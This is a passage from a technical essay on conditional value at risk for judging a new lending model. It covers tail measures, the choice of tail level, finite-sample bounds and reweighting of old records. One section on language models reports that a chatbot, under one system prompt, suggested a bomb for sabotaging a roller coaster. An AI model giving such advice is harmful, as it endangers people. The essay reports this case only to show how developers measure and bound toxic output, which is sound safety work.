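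The European Commission attributes the trouble to a test that compares a model's profits and losses with the desk's actual ones, and to data requirements for rarely traded risks. Neither is an objection to expected shortfall as a measure, so it still matters that regulators who had used VaR for years concluded that it left out too much. But they were choosing between two measures of the tail for institutions that must survive their own losses, whereas a lender is choosing between the tail and the average, and the losses fall on its applicants.

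### The case for the mean

A defender of the mean can agree that severe harms deserve more weight but argue that the scoring of losses should provide it. If losing 20 units is more than 20 times as bad as losing 1, the lender should score it that way before averaging. Suppose the lender squares every loss. Model A, under which everyone loses 1 unit, then has a mean of 1, and model B, under which 5 per cent lose 20 units and the rest lose nothing, has a mean of 0.05 × 400 = 20. Before squaring, both models had a mean of 1.

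John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave this reply a theoretical basis in the 1940s. They proved that anyone whose choices between gambles satisfy a few axioms chooses as if to maximise the expected value of a *utility* function, which already reflects that person's attitude to risk. If the repercussion is the negative of such a utility, the lender needs only its mean, and applying CVaR to it would count the aversion to risk twice.

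CVaR violates one of the axioms, *independence*. If someone prefers one gamble to another, the axiom requires her to keep that preference when a third gamble has the same chance of replacing whichever one she chooses, because her choice makes no difference if the replacement happens.

At α = 0.1, a sure cost of 1 has a CVaR of 1, and a 5 per cent chance of a cost of 12 has a CVaR of 0.05 × 12 / 0.1 = 6, so a lender that chooses by CVaR prefers the sure cost. Suppose a coin is tossed first. On heads the applicant bears a cost of 20 whatever the lender chose, and on tails she gets the option it chose. The worst tenth of cases now consists entirely of 20s under either option, so both CVaRs are 20 and the lender no longer prefers the sure cost.

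The order can even reverse. Compare a sure cost of 7 with the same 5 per cent chance of 12, and then add an 8 per cent chance that the applicant loses her job and bears a cost of 20 regardless of the lender's choice:

| | Sure cost of 7 | 5% chance of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR of the option alone | 7 | 6 |
| CVaR with the 8% chance of 20 | (0.08 × 20 + 0.02 × 7) / 0.1 = 17.4 | (0.08 × 20 + 0.02 × 12) / 0.1 = 18.4 |
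| Mean with the 8% chance of 20 | 8.04 | 2.15 |

The risk of job loss is the same under both options, yet it makes the lender switch from the gamble to the sure cost. The lender then imposes a cost of 7 on 92 applicants in every 100 to spare fewer than 5 of them a cost of 12. This is hard to defend as concern for the worst off, since the 8 who lost their jobs get nothing from it.

CVaR violates independence because the t in its minimum formula, t + E[max(R − t, 0)] / α, is the VaR, which depends on the distribution. With a fixed t, the formula would be an ordinary mean of a cost that rises more steeply above t, and ordinary means satisfy independence. The risk of job loss moves the VaR from 0 to 12 for the gamble, and costs below the new VaR drop out of the comparison. A lender that knows the level at which losses become serious, such as the point where applicants start to miss rent payments,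 can fix t there and constrain the mean excess E[max(R − t, 0)] instead. The mean excess seems the better measure whenever such a level exists.

The standard answer to the argument for averaging utilities is that the recorded quantity is rarely a utility. Weber and colleagues discuss a social media platform where the repercussion is the number of times a user later interacts with extremist content. Nobody knows whether 40 interactions are twice as bad as 20 or ten times as bad. To use the mean properly, the platform would have to choose a curve that converts interactions into harm, whereas CVaR only requires it to choose α.

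CVaR's advantage over a utility curve is practical. A regulator or a customer can understand "the average over the worst tenth" and argue about whether a tenth is the right share, but few of them could do the same with a utility curve. CVaR still needs a meaningful scale, because it averages the recorded numbers within the tail, so one user with 40 interactions and one with none count the same as two users with 20. Choosing α, which sets the size of the tail, is also as much a value judgement as choosing a utility curve.

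### When one decision follows another

The reversal in the table causes more trouble if the lender decides in stages. Suppose the applicant might lose her job in the first year, and the lender chooses between the sure cost of 7 and the gamble a year later. At the start, a lender that minimises CVaR plans to choose the sure cost, which has a CVaR of 17.4 against 18.4 for the gamble. If the applicant still has her job a year later, the CVaRs are 7 and 6, so the lender switches to the gamble, although nothing unexpected has happened. This is called *time inconsistency*. A lender that minimises the mean of a fixed cost function doesn't have this problem, because the best choice after the first year was already part of the best plan at the start.

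The lender could commit to the original plan, but it would then have to act on a comparison it no longer finds convincing. It could also apply CVaR stage by stage, working backwards. The options in the later choice then have values of 7 and 6. Substituting these values for the options gives 17.4 and (0.08 × 20 + 0.02 × 6) / 0.1 = 17.2 at the outset, so the lender prefers the gamble at both stages. However, it is hard to say what 17.2 is the average of, since the average over the worst tenth of applicants under the gamble is 18.4.

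Keramati and colleagues mention a version of the problem in a footnote. The treatment policy with the best CVaR may have to depend on how well the patient has done so far as well as on her present state. For simplicity, they searched only among policies that depend on the present state alone. They accepted that the result could be suboptimal, but it still did well in their simulators.

In Weber and colleagues' setting, each record contains one prediction and one repercussion, so a lender that makes one decision per applicant can ignore this issue. It matters when a model sets the same customer's credit limit every month.

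### What other measures leave out

Every summary of a distribution discards some information. The table compares six summaries for model B, using α = 0.1 for those that need a tail level.

| Measure | Value for model B | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | How losses are spread over people |
| Variance | 19 | Whether a deviation is a loss or a gain |
| VaR | 0 | The size of losses beyond the cut-off |
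| CVaR | 10 | Everyone outside the worst tenth, and differences within it |
| Entropic VaR | 17.7 | Usually nothing completely, though mild cases count for little |
| Worst case | 20 | How many people suffer it |

Variance is the least suitable measure. It would also be 19 if 5 per cent of people *gained* 20 units and nobody lost anything, so a limit on variance would rule out a harmless improvement. It is 0 for any model that harms everyone equally, however badly.

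The worst case doesn't have this defect, but it ignores probability. A lender that minimised it would choose a model that almost ruins every applicant over one that ruins one applicant in a million. The lender also can't estimate the worst case from records, since the worst outcome so far may not be the worst possible. In practice it would have to use a theoretical maximum, which is usually the same for every model.

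CVaR has serious omissions, because it ignores both the losses outside the tail and how losses are distributed within it. Suppose that 100 people out of 1,000 lose 10 units each. The CVaR at α = 0.1, which is the average loss among the worst-off 100, is 10 whether the other 900 lose nothing or 9.9 units each, so a limit on the CVaR should usually accompany a limit on the mean. The CVaR is also 10 if 50 people lose 20 units each and nobody else loses anything, even though the losses are then concentrated on half as many people.

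*Entropic value at risk* (EVaR), which Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced around 2012, does distinguish them:

EVaR = the minimum over all z > 0 of { (1/z) × ln( E[exp(zR)] / α ) }

The exponential makes large losses count disproportionately more. In the reweighted form of CVaR, a critic could not give anyone a weight above 1/α. For EVaR, the critic may give an individual more than that, as long as the reweighted distribution's relative entropy, a standard measure of its distance from the original, is at most ln(1/α). EVaR is never below CVaR or above the worst case. It is 17.7 for model B and 10 when 100 people lose 10 each and the rest lose nothing.

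EVaR is coherent, like CVaR, but it is harder to use. It is infinite for heavy-tailed distributions, including the lognormal, which economists often use for incomes. An EVaR of 17.7 also doesn't correspond to the losses of any identifiable group of people. With CVaR, a lender can tell a regulator that the worst-off tenth would lose 10 units on average, and the regulator can check that group's losses.

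### Choosing the tail level

Existing uses give little guidance on choosing α. The Basel rules use 0.025 and Keramati and colleagues used 0.25, both for purposes that have little to do with lending. A few considerations can still narrow the range.

One is the size of the groups that the lender wants to protect. As no group that makes up at least a share α of the population can have an average repercussion above the CVaR, a lender worried about harm to any group as large as 4 per cent of its applicants should set α at 0.04 or lower. (If it knows which groups it has in mind, it can constrain each of them separately.)

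Harm that the model can't influence is a reason to choose a larger α. If 8 per cent of applicants will lose their jobs and suffer the worst losses under any model, then at α = 0.08 the CVaR averages only those applicants' losses and is the same for every model. The lender needs an α well above 0.08, or a repercussion that excludes the effects of unemployment. It can check the old records for this problem by testing whether the worst outcomes were related to the model's predictions.

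A small α also requires more data, because fewer records fall into the tail. A lender can reasonably choose a larger α for this reason, but it should say so rather than present the choice as a judgement about whose losses matter.

Evaluators should choose the tail level α before they see the results. A lender that computes the CVaR at twenty tail levels and then picks the one at which its new model passes has defeated the purpose of the test. Showing the whole curve, from small values of α up to the mean at α = 1, helps in discussing the model, provided that the rule for accepting or rejecting it was settled beforehand.

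### Checking the figure after deployment

Once the new model is in use, the lender will want to know whether its forecast of the CVaR was right. If two analysts forecast the mean, the lender can score each one by averaging the squared differences between the forecast and the observed outcomes. In the long run, the analyst closer to the true mean will have the lower average. Quantiles, including VaR, have a different scoring rule. Statisticians call a quantity *elicitable* if some rule exists whose expected penalty is lowest at the true value. Tilmann Gneiting showed in 2011 that CVaR isn't elicitable.

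The two towns in which pooling raised the CVaR prove that no scoring rule always gives the correct CVaR forecast the lowest expected penalty. At α = 0.1, the CVaR was 10 in each town and 12.5 for both together. If such a rule existed, a forecast of 10 would have the lowest expected penalty in each town. It would also have the lowest expected penalty for the pooled customers, because their expected penalty is the average of the penalties in the two towns. But the correct forecast for the pooled customers is 12.5.

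Forecasts of expected shortfall can still be tested, though some people in finance concluded that they can't because CVaR is not elicitable on its own. Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel showed in 2016 that VaR and CVaR are elicitable as a pair. The minimum formula suggests why. Once the lender has a value v for the VaR, the CVaR is the mean of v + max(R − v, 0)/α, and the lender can check a mean. A wrong v can only make this mean too high, so a lender that fixed v in advance and claimed a CVaR of at most 15 can test the claim by averaging the quantity over the applicants it has served. Apart from sampling error, a result below 15 supports the claim, but a result above 15 may only mean that v was a poor choice.

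Bank regulators set capital by expected shortfall but test a bank's model indirectly, by counting the days on which losses exceed the model's VaR forecast. Testing is harder for them than for the lender because a bank's portfolio changes daily, so they can compare each forecast with only one outcome. The lender can observe thousands of outcomes under the same model, though it has to wait two years for them.

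### Bad outcomes and harm from the change

So far, "repercussion" has meant an applicant's outcome under one model. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants lose 20 points each under the old model, and a different 50 do under the new one. Switching models makes 50 people 20 points worse off, but the CVaR at α = 0.1 stays at 10 and every other measure in the table is unchanged, because the distribution of outcomes is the same.

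Kallus (2022) argues in *Treatment Effect Risk* that this kind of harm should have its own measure. He writes that comparing two distributions of outcomes makes sense for a policymaker choosing between lotteries, but that a concern for equity should focus on individuals. He therefore applies CVaR to the *individual treatment effect*, the difference between a person's outcome with and without a change. In terms of losses, this is D = R(π) − R(β) for the same person. In the example, D is 20 for 50 people, −20 for another 50 and 0 for the other 900, so the CVaR of D at α = 0.1 is (50 × 20 + 50 × 0) / 100 = 10. If the same 50 people had lost out under both models, the CVaR would be 0.

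Nobody observes D, because each applicant lives through only one decision. Records from both models, however many, show how outcomes are distributed under each model but not how a person's outcome under one relates to their outcome under the other. Kallus illustrates how much this matters with normally distributed outcomes that have a standard deviation of 1 under both models. If the means are equal, the CVaR of the effect at the worst tenth, expressed as a loss, is 1.75 × √(2 − 2ρ), where ρ is here the correlation between a person's two outcomes. This is 0 when ρ = 1, since nobody is harmed, about 2.5 when ρ = 0, and 3.5 when ρ = −1. The data would look the same in all three cases, even in a perfectly randomised experiment.

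What data can reveal is the average effect among people with the same features, and Kallus uses this to bound the CVaR. Translated into costs, his main result is

CVaR(D) ≥ CVaR(τ(X))

where τ(X) is now the average effect for people with features X, not a threshold. The left side is the average effect in the worst-affected group of size α, however one picks its members. The right side considers only groups that the features can define, so it can't be larger. In the example of the 50 and the 50, suppose that everyone who loses is under 25, everyone who gains is over 60, and nobody else is in either age range. Age then reveals the whole effect, and the bound is 10. If the winners and losers have identical features, their effects cancel out and the bound is 0, although the true figure is still 10. Kallus proves that no better bound is possible from the average effects alone.

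A lender can use this bound to establish that a change does harm, but never that it is safe. To establish safety, the lender needs a limit on the other side, which depends on how much effects vary among people with the same features. Kallus shows that the true CVaR exceeds the bound by at most 1/(2α) times the average standard deviation of this leftover variation. At α = 0.1, that is five times the average standard deviation, which will often be too large to be useful. The leftover variation also depends on the unobservable correlation. The lender can assume a correlation of −1, the worst case, and get a valid but loose limit, or assume a milder value and justify it.

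Kallus applied the method to a large randomised experiment on job-search counselling in France, and considered a hypothetical switch from privately run to publicly run counselling. On average, the switch would raise the share of people in work within six months by 1.22 percentage points (90 per cent confidence interval −0.35 to 2.8). A policymaker might well approve it, particularly if it saved money. But using the full set of features, including age, education, work experience and region, Kallus found with 90 per cent confidence that the average effect was negative in some group making up 56 per cent of the unemployed.

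That result is striking, but it doesn't mean that 56 per cent of people would each be worse off. Because the outcome is whether or not a person finds work, at most half the population can be harmed individually if the average effect is positive, as Kallus notes in a footnote. The finding also depended on the features he used. With only four of them (age, leaving school early, African national origin and living in the Paris region), he found no significant risk, but using fewer features weakens the bound, so this is not evidence that the switch would be safe.

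Whether a lender should constrain the CVaR of outcomes or of effects depends on what it owes applicants. The premise that other people's gains don't make up for a person's loss seems to favour effects, since in the swap the 50 new losers get nothing from the 50 who escape. But measuring harm from the status quo also gives people who did well under the old model a claim to keep their advantage. Suppose 50 people lose 20 points each under the old model, and 10 *other* people lose 20 points each under the new one. The CVaR of outcomes falls from 10 to 2, but the CVaR of effects is 10 × 20 / 100 = 2, so a rule that allowed no harm from the change would block the new model, and the original 50 would still bear their losses. A lender may have reason to accept that if it has promised existing customers not to make them worse off, but it has much less reason if it is choosing a model for future applicants,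 who have no claim on the old model's decisions.

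## Bounding conditional value at risk from a model's own outcomes

A lender that wants to limit the CVaR of its applicants' outcomes has to estimate it from a finite number of records. This is easiest when the records come from the model being evaluated, for instance because the lender tried its new model on 1,000 randomly chosen applicants and recorded their savings rates two years later. The only problem is then sampling error, whereas using records from a different model adds a second problem.

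### Why the sample figure is too optimistic

The obvious estimate is the *sample CVaR*, the average over the worst αn of the n records. With 1,000 records and α = 0.1, it averages only 100 records, and the other 900 only determine which 100 are the worst. Under model B, where 5 per cent of people lose 20 units and the rest lose nothing, the sample CVaR typically misses the true value of 10 by about 1.4, because the number of losers varies by about 7 and each loser adds 0.2 to the estimate. The estimate is too low in nearly half of all samples, so a lender that compared it directly with the threshold τ would approve many models whose true CVaR is slightly over the limit.

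The sample CVaR also tends to be lower than the true CVaR. In the minimum formula, t + E[max(R − t, 0)] / α, the lender replaces the expected value with the average over its records, then picks the t that minimizes the result. If it used the true VaR as t, the result would be right on average. The t it picks can't give a larger result than the true VaR would on the same records, and often gives a smaller one.

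An extreme case is a sample of ten records at α = 0.1, where the sample CVaR is the loss on the worst record. Under model B, about 60 per cent of such samples contain no losers and give 0, and the others give 20. The average is about 8, against a true CVaR of 10. With 1,000 records, this bias is negligible at α = 0.1 but still noticeable at α = 0.05, where the true CVaR is 20. No sample can exceed 20, and every sample with fewer than 50 losers gives less, so the average is about 18.9.

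### Two upper bounds

The lender therefore needs to add a margin to the sample CVaR, large enough that the total U is at or above the true CVaR with probability at least 1 − δ. The first such margin comes from Brown (2007), in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk*. If every cost lies between a and b, the distribution is continuous and the records are independent, then

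U = sample CVaR + (b − a) × √( 5 ln(3/δ) / (αn) )

For costs between 0 and 20, with n = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and α = 0.1, the margin is 9.05. A sample CVaR of 10 gives an upper bound of 19.05, barely below the maximum of 20. (Model B isn't continuous, so strictly the theorem applies only to a version of it with a little smooth noise added.)

*Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk* (Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2019) gives another bound, which doesn't add a fixed margin to the sample CVaR. It can be derived in four steps by considering how far the whole estimated distribution function could be from the true one.

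**Limit the error in the distribution function.** Let F̂(v) be the share of records with a repercussion of at most v. F̂ is the *empirical distribution function*, and it differs from the true F by chance. Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1956 that large differences are very unlikely, and Pascal Massart found the best constant for their inequality in 1990. With probability at least 1 − δ, F̂(v) exceeds F(v) by no more than

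ε = √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

at every v simultaneously. This holds for any distribution, continuous or not, provided that the records are independent and δ is at most 0.5. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.0387. (A band that limits errors in both directions needs ln(2/δ) instead of ln(1/δ). An upper bound on CVaR needs only one direction, because the danger is that F̂ is too high and makes losses look rarer than they are.)

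L is the lowest curve that F could follow. Below b, L(v) is the larger of F̂(v) − ε and 0. At b it jumps to 1, because no cost exceeds b. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true F is nowhere below L.

**Show that the lowest curve has the largest CVaR.** For costs that never exceed b, the average of the quantiles in the tail can also be written as

CVaR = b − (1/α) × ∫ max(F(v) − (1 − α), 0) dv, with v running up to b

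Under model B, F(v) is 0.95 for all v from 0 up to 20, so this gives the correct value, 20 − (20 × 0.05)/0.1 = 10. Lowering F anywhere cannot increase the integral, so it cannot reduce the CVaR. The CVaR computed from L is therefore at least as large as the true CVaR whenever F is never below L.

**Calculate the CVaR of the lowest curve.** Sort the records from smallest to largest, call them Z₁ to Zₙ, and set Zₙ₊₁ = b. Since L is a staircase, the integral becomes a sum:

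U = b − (1/α) × Σ (Zᵢ₊₁ − Zᵢ) × max(i/n − ε − (1 − α), 0), with i running from 1 to n

If 50 of the 1,000 records show a loss of 20 units, the only gap between neighbouring records is at i = 950, so U = 20 − 20 × (0.95 − 0.0387 − 0.9)/0.1 = 17.7.

A simpler calculation gives the same number. L is the distribution that results from assigning the maximum loss to the least affected share ε of the sample. For every 1,000 applicants, the lender treats another 38.7 as having lost 20 units, so the average loss over the worst hundred is (50 + 38.7) × 20 / 100 = 17.7.

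Thomas and Learned-Miller's upper bound on CVaR, which the lender needs, is lower than Brown's in this example. They report that it may be looser than Brown's in some cases, but it was significantly tighter in most of those they tested. They prove that their lower bound is always tighter. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees*, overstate the 2019 results by calling the bounds tighter without noting that the upper bound may be looser.

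Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound adds at most (b − a)ε/α to the sample CVaR. For any n, it is certain to be lower than Brown's bound when α is above ln(1/δ) / (10 ln(3/δ)), which is 0.073 for δ = 0.05. At smaller tail levels Brown's bound can be lower, because its margin grows in proportion to 1/√α as α shrinks, while the margin of Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound can grow in proportion to 1/α.

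### How many records a small tail needs

If ε is at least α, the pretend losers fill the entire tail, and U equals b whatever the records contain. Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound therefore can't improve on the known maximum until n exceeds ln(1/δ)/(2α²). Brown's bound can't do so until its margin is smaller than the range of costs, which takes more than 5 ln(3/δ)/α records. For δ = 0.05, the minimum numbers are roughly these:

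| Tail level α | Thomas and Learned-Miller | Brown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 150 | 205 |
| 0.05 | 600 | 410 |
| 0.025 | 2,400 | 820 |
| 0.01 | 15,000 | 2,050 |

The figures for Brown's bound are a best case because they assume the sample CVaR is at the bottom of the range. If it is halfway up, the bound needs four times as many records, though at α = 0.01 that is still only 8,200, compared with 15,000.

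A bound can still be too loose to be useful after the sample passes the minimum size. Under model B at α = 0.1, Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound stays at 20 until there are about 600 records, rather than 150, because the people who actually lose 20 units make up half of the tail. If their share of the sample stays at 5 per cent as it grows, the bound reaches 15 at about 2,400 records and 12 at about 15,000. A lender that set τ at 12 would therefore need records from about 15,000 applicants before it could approve a model whose CVaR is 10.

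Much of this caution is unnecessary, because the band has the same width everywhere while the sampling error shrinks towards the tails. With 1,000 records, the standard deviation of F̂ is about 0.016 where F is 0.5 and only 0.007 where F is 0.95. So an ε of 0.0387 is about 2.4 standard deviations in the middle of the distribution and more than 5 in the tail, where the lender needs precision. If the lender knew that 0 and 20 were the only possible losses, it could use an exact binomial calculation to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that at most 6.3 per cent of people lose 20 units, and therefore that the CVaR is at most 12.6.

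Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, draw a lower curve that is closer to F̂ in the tail, using a method that Robert Berk and Douglas Jones published in 1979. For a continuous distribution, the value of F at the i-th smallest of n records follows a Beta(i, n − i + 1) distribution, whatever F is. This distribution is narrow for the smallest and largest records and wide for those in the middle, so the curve can allow less error at the ends. Snell and colleagues also ignore records too small to affect the tail in question, which lets them tighten the curve further there. As before, the lower curve's CVaR is the upper bound.

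They tested this on MS-COCO, a collection of photographs in which a model has to list the objects it detects. The loss for each photograph ran from 0 to 1, and the task was to choose the score at which the model reports an object. At α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a band of equal width guaranteed a CVaR of at most 0.971, which is close to no guarantee at all. The truncated Berk-Jones curve guaranteed 0.419. The CVaR on test photographs was about 0.23 for the first method's choice and 0.21 for the second's, so even the better guarantee was twice the real figure. (All the bounds were wider than they would be for a single model, because they had to hold for every candidate setting at once.)

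*Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) still calls Thomas and Learned-Miller's bounds the state of the art, and recovers them as a special case of a more general result. Judging by the MS-COCO figures, a lender interested in a small tail should probably look for another bound. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) gives one for costs between 0 and 1, with a margin that depends on the CVaR itself instead of the range of possible costs. That should help most when severe losses are possible but very rare.

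### Why the maximum has to be known

Every calculation so far has used b, the largest repercussion that could occur. Without b, no number of records can rule out a huge CVaR. Suppose one applicant in 100,000 would lose a million units. The chance that 1,000 records include such a person is about 1 per cent, yet at α = 0.1 these rare cases add 0.00001 × 1,000,000 / 0.1 = 100 to the CVaR. If the loss were ten times larger, they would add 1,000 instead, and the chance of seeing one in the records would still be about 1 per cent.

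The upper bound depends on b, although Thomas and Learned-Miller's article stated that it did not. A reader, Joe Vincent, noticed the mistake, and Thomas (2020) corrected it in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*, which says that the smallest possible cost is what the bound doesn't depend on. In the derivation, b is the loss that the lender assigns to its 38.7 pretend losers. If the lender could only be sure that nobody loses more than 100 units, the same records would give an upper bound of (0.0387 × 100 + 0.05 × 20)/0.1 = 48.7 instead of 17.7.

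The largest loss in the records can't serve as the maximum, since the next applicant may lose more. Some repercussions have a natural maximum. For example, an applicant can't spend more than 24 months of a two-year period in arrears. For others, the lender can impose a maximum, such as by counting every loss above 20 units as 20. The bound is then valid for the capped losses, but it treats a loss of 200 units the same as a loss of 20. The ability to distinguish between such losses was a reason for preferring CVaR to VaR.

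*Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) derives bounds for costs with no maximum by making other assumptions about the tail, such as that large losses become rare at least as fast as under a normal distribution with a known spread. That assumption may be reasonable for measurement errors, but it is doubtful for debts and incomes, whose tails are much heavier.

If repercussions have heavy tails, a weaker assumption is needed, such as a limit M on the average *squared* repercussion. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the worst-off share ε of people can then contribute at most √(Mε) to the population's average loss, however large their individual losses are. This term replaces ε × b in the derivation. Under model B the average squared loss is 20, and a lender that knew this would get an upper bound of (√(20 × 0.0387) + 0.05 × 20)/0.1 = 18.8 without knowing any maximum.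 With M = 100 it would get 29.7. But the lender can't learn M from its records alone, because a loss too rare to appear in them can also make the average squared loss arbitrarily large.

### Choosing prompts and filters for language models

Developers of language models can often avoid the lender's difficulties. They can run a candidate model on thousands of prompts and score its answers before any customer sees one. The usual scores for toxic language run from 0 to 1, so the maximum is known. Researchers have used tail bounds in this setting to decide which version of a system is fit to deploy.

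Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Risk Control*, applied such bounds to system prompts, the instructions a developer puts before each user's question. They compared 20 candidates for a chatbot built on the Flan-T5-XXL model, using 3,500 questions. One program scored the answers for helpfulness, and another, Detoxify, scored them for toxicity. Their rule was to pick the most helpful prompt for which they could bound the toxicity of at least 92.5 per cent of answers at 0.05 or less, with 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05).

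On new questions, the prompt with the highest helpfulness score exceeded the toxicity limit, while the prompt selected under the rule stayed within it. The two prompts have similar wording. The first asks the chatbot to provide accurate information, share wisdom and be friendly, and the second asks it to spread positivity, share knowledge and be kind. When asked how to sabotage a roller coaster, the chatbot suggested a bomb if given the first prompt but refused to help if given the second. This difference would have been hard to predict from reading the prompts, which is a good reason to measure the outcomes.

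However, this experiment limited a quantile, the VaR at α = 0.075, so up to 75 in every 1,000 answers could be as toxic as the scale allows without breaking the limit. Zollo and colleagues' method can also bound CVaR, which would be the better choice if a few extremely toxic answers matter more than many mildly rude ones.

Testing 20 candidate prompts gives a bad one 20 chances to pass by luck. The simplest correction is to use δ/20 for each candidate. With the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz band and δ = 0.05, this exactly doubles the number of records needed for the same precision, because ln(400) is twice ln(20).

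Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, bound CVaR itself. Their system generates several answers to a prompt, discards those that an automatic scorer rates above a toxicity cut-off set by the developer, and may return any of the rest. A strict cut-off is safe, but the model may have to generate many answers before one passes. To choose the cut-off, Chen and colleagues collect human ratings of answers to a sample of prompts and record the worst rating among the answers that pass at each cut-off. They then choose the most lenient cut-off at which an upper bound on the CVaR of those worst ratings is still within the limit. The bound holds however unreliable the automatic scorer is, because it concerns only the human ratings, but with a less reliable scorer the model has to generate more answers.

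Their preferred bound treats the sample CVaR as normally distributed:

U = sample CVaR + z × s / (α√n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the records after raising every value below the sample VaR to the sample VaR, and z is 1.645 for δ = 0.05. For model B with 1,000 records, s is 4.36 and the upper bound is 12.3, far below the older methods' bounds of 17.7 and 19.05. But the probability that the bound holds is exactly 1 − δ only in the limit, as the number of records grows. Chen and colleagues promise guarantees for finite samples in their introduction, but their theorem doesn't provide them, so an algorithm that relied on this bound would be quasi-Seldonian.

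The experiment tested three bounds on 10,000 prompts with 40 answers each from LLaMA 2 7B, using 60 per cent of the prompts to choose the cut-off and the rest to check it. At tail levels of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, all three kept the average CVaR on the test prompts below the limit. The normal approximation came closest to the limit and so needed the fewest answers per prompt. The equal-width band was the most wasteful, and both it and Berk-Jones became more wasteful as the tail shrank. Fewer answers were also needed when the automatic scorer agreed better with the human ratings. With at most 15 repetitions per method, though, the experiment couldn't establish whether the normal approximation holds 95 per cent of the time.

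A larger test suggests that the normal approximation may fall short when records are scarce. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) repeated each of its experiments 1,000 times, using 200 records to choose a setting and 500 to test it. The tasks were outlining polyps in medical images, labelling photographs and recognising emotions in text. At a tail level of 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the normal approximation kept the CVaR within the limit in about 84 per cent of trials instead of the intended 90, while Berk-Jones did so in all of them. The actual shortfall may be smaller, because the CVaR of 500 test cases varies by chance and can exceed the limit even when the true CVaR doesn't.

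Berk-Jones succeeded in every trial because it was too conservative. In the photograph task, where the limit was 0.4, it kept the CVaR 0.325 below the limit on average, which required the model to list 6.8 objects per photograph. Shi and colleagues propose a method that kept the CVaR within the limit in 96 per cent of trials, with a gap of 0.082 and only 3.3 objects per photograph.

Their method simulates how a future batch of cases might fall into the gaps between the existing records. Over repeated draws of both records and batch, every possible set of counts of cases per gap is equally likely. The method therefore draws many sets of counts at random, gives each future case the largest value in its gap, calculates the CVaR for each set and takes a high quantile of the results. For model B with 1,000 records and a very large future batch, this gives about 12.6, the same as the exact binomial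 calculation.

Shi and colleagues present a proof that the method is valid for finite samples. The proof deserves an independent check, because the counts are equally likely only on average over possible records, not for the particular records the lender holds. When the measure is the mean and the batch is very large, the method matches one that Learned-Miller and Thomas proposed in 2019 and conjectured to be valid.

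None of the language-model experiments used people to rate the toxicity of the answers. Zollo and colleagues used Detoxify. Chen and colleagues used Detoxify's scores in place of human ratings, and a copy of Detoxify retrained on skewed data as the automatic scorer. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026), which adjusts the cut-off over time as the answers change, uses the same setup. The bounds hold for whatever ratings are used to compute them, so a developer that wants to limit harm as people perceive it still has to pay people to rate a few thousand answers.

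## Reweighting old records to estimate a new model's outcomes

The old model's records contain the kinds of outcome that the new model would cause, but in the wrong proportions. Suppose that, for applicants with certain features, the old model was equally likely to predict repayment or default, while the new model would predict repayment with a probability of 0.9. Under the new model, repayment predictions would be 1.8 times as common among these applicants as they are in the records, and default predictions only 0.2 times as common. The lender can correct the proportions by counting each record 1.8 or 0.2 times. This factor is the *importance weight*:

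ρ = π(X, Ŷ) / β(X, Ŷ)

Each record's weight is the probability of the recorded prediction under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. Weber and colleagues estimate the new model's average repercussion by multiplying each recorded repercussion by its weight and averaging the products.

### Why the weighted average is correct

Take all applicants with features x and true label y, and let m(x, y, ŷ) be their average repercussion after a prediction ŷ. The old model makes this prediction with probability β(x, ŷ), so the weighted repercussion averages

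E[ρR | x, y] = Σ β(x, ŷ) × [π(x, ŷ) / β(x, ŷ)] × m(x, y, ŷ) = Σ π(x, ŷ) × m(x, y, ŷ)

where the sums run over the possible predictions. The old model's probabilities cancel, which leaves the average repercussion that the same applicants would have under the new model. Averaging over all kinds of applicant gives E[ρR] = E[R(π)]. For a single group, such as the under-30s, the lender uses only that group's records.

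The proof relies on three conditions:

- The lender must know the probability with which the old model drew each recorded prediction. If it divides by any other number, the probabilities don't cancel.
- The old model must have had some chance of making every prediction that the new model might make. Otherwise a term is missing from the first sum that belongs in the second.
- As before, a prediction must have the same effect whichever model made it, so that m(x, y, ŷ) is the same under both.

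Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, add that the new model must not depend on the records used to evaluate it. In any set of records, some predictions precede bad outcomes by chance. A model trained on those records can learn to give these predictions a low probability, which lowers their weights and makes the model look safer than it is. The lender therefore has to set aside some records for evaluation before training the model.

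### Why weighted costs give the wrong CVaR

It is tempting to calculate the CVaR of the products ρR as well. A model with two labels shows what goes wrong:

| | Label 0 | Label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the applicant | 0 | 10 |
| Probability under the old model | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability under the new model | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Weight | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Weighted cost | 0 | 2 |

Half of the weighted costs are 2 and the other half are 0, so their mean is 1. This equals the new model's true mean cost, because a tenth of applicants would lose 10 under that model. But at α = 0.1 the CVaR of the weighted costs is 2, while the new model's true CVaR is 10.

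Weighting the costs can also make the CVaR too high. If the new model chose label 1 nine times out of ten, the weighted cost for that label and the CVaR would both be 18, although nobody can lose more than 10.

A mean depends only on how many people lose multiplied by how much they lose. Multiplying the losses by weights preserves this product, but it can turn a tenth of applicants losing 10 into half of them losing 2. To estimate CVaR, the weights have to change how many people each record represents and keep the size of the loss the same.

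### Weighting the people

Chandak and colleagues do this by weighting the indicator 1(R ≤ v) instead of the repercussion:

F̂(v) = (1/n) × Σ ρᵢ × 1(Rᵢ ≤ v), summed over the n records

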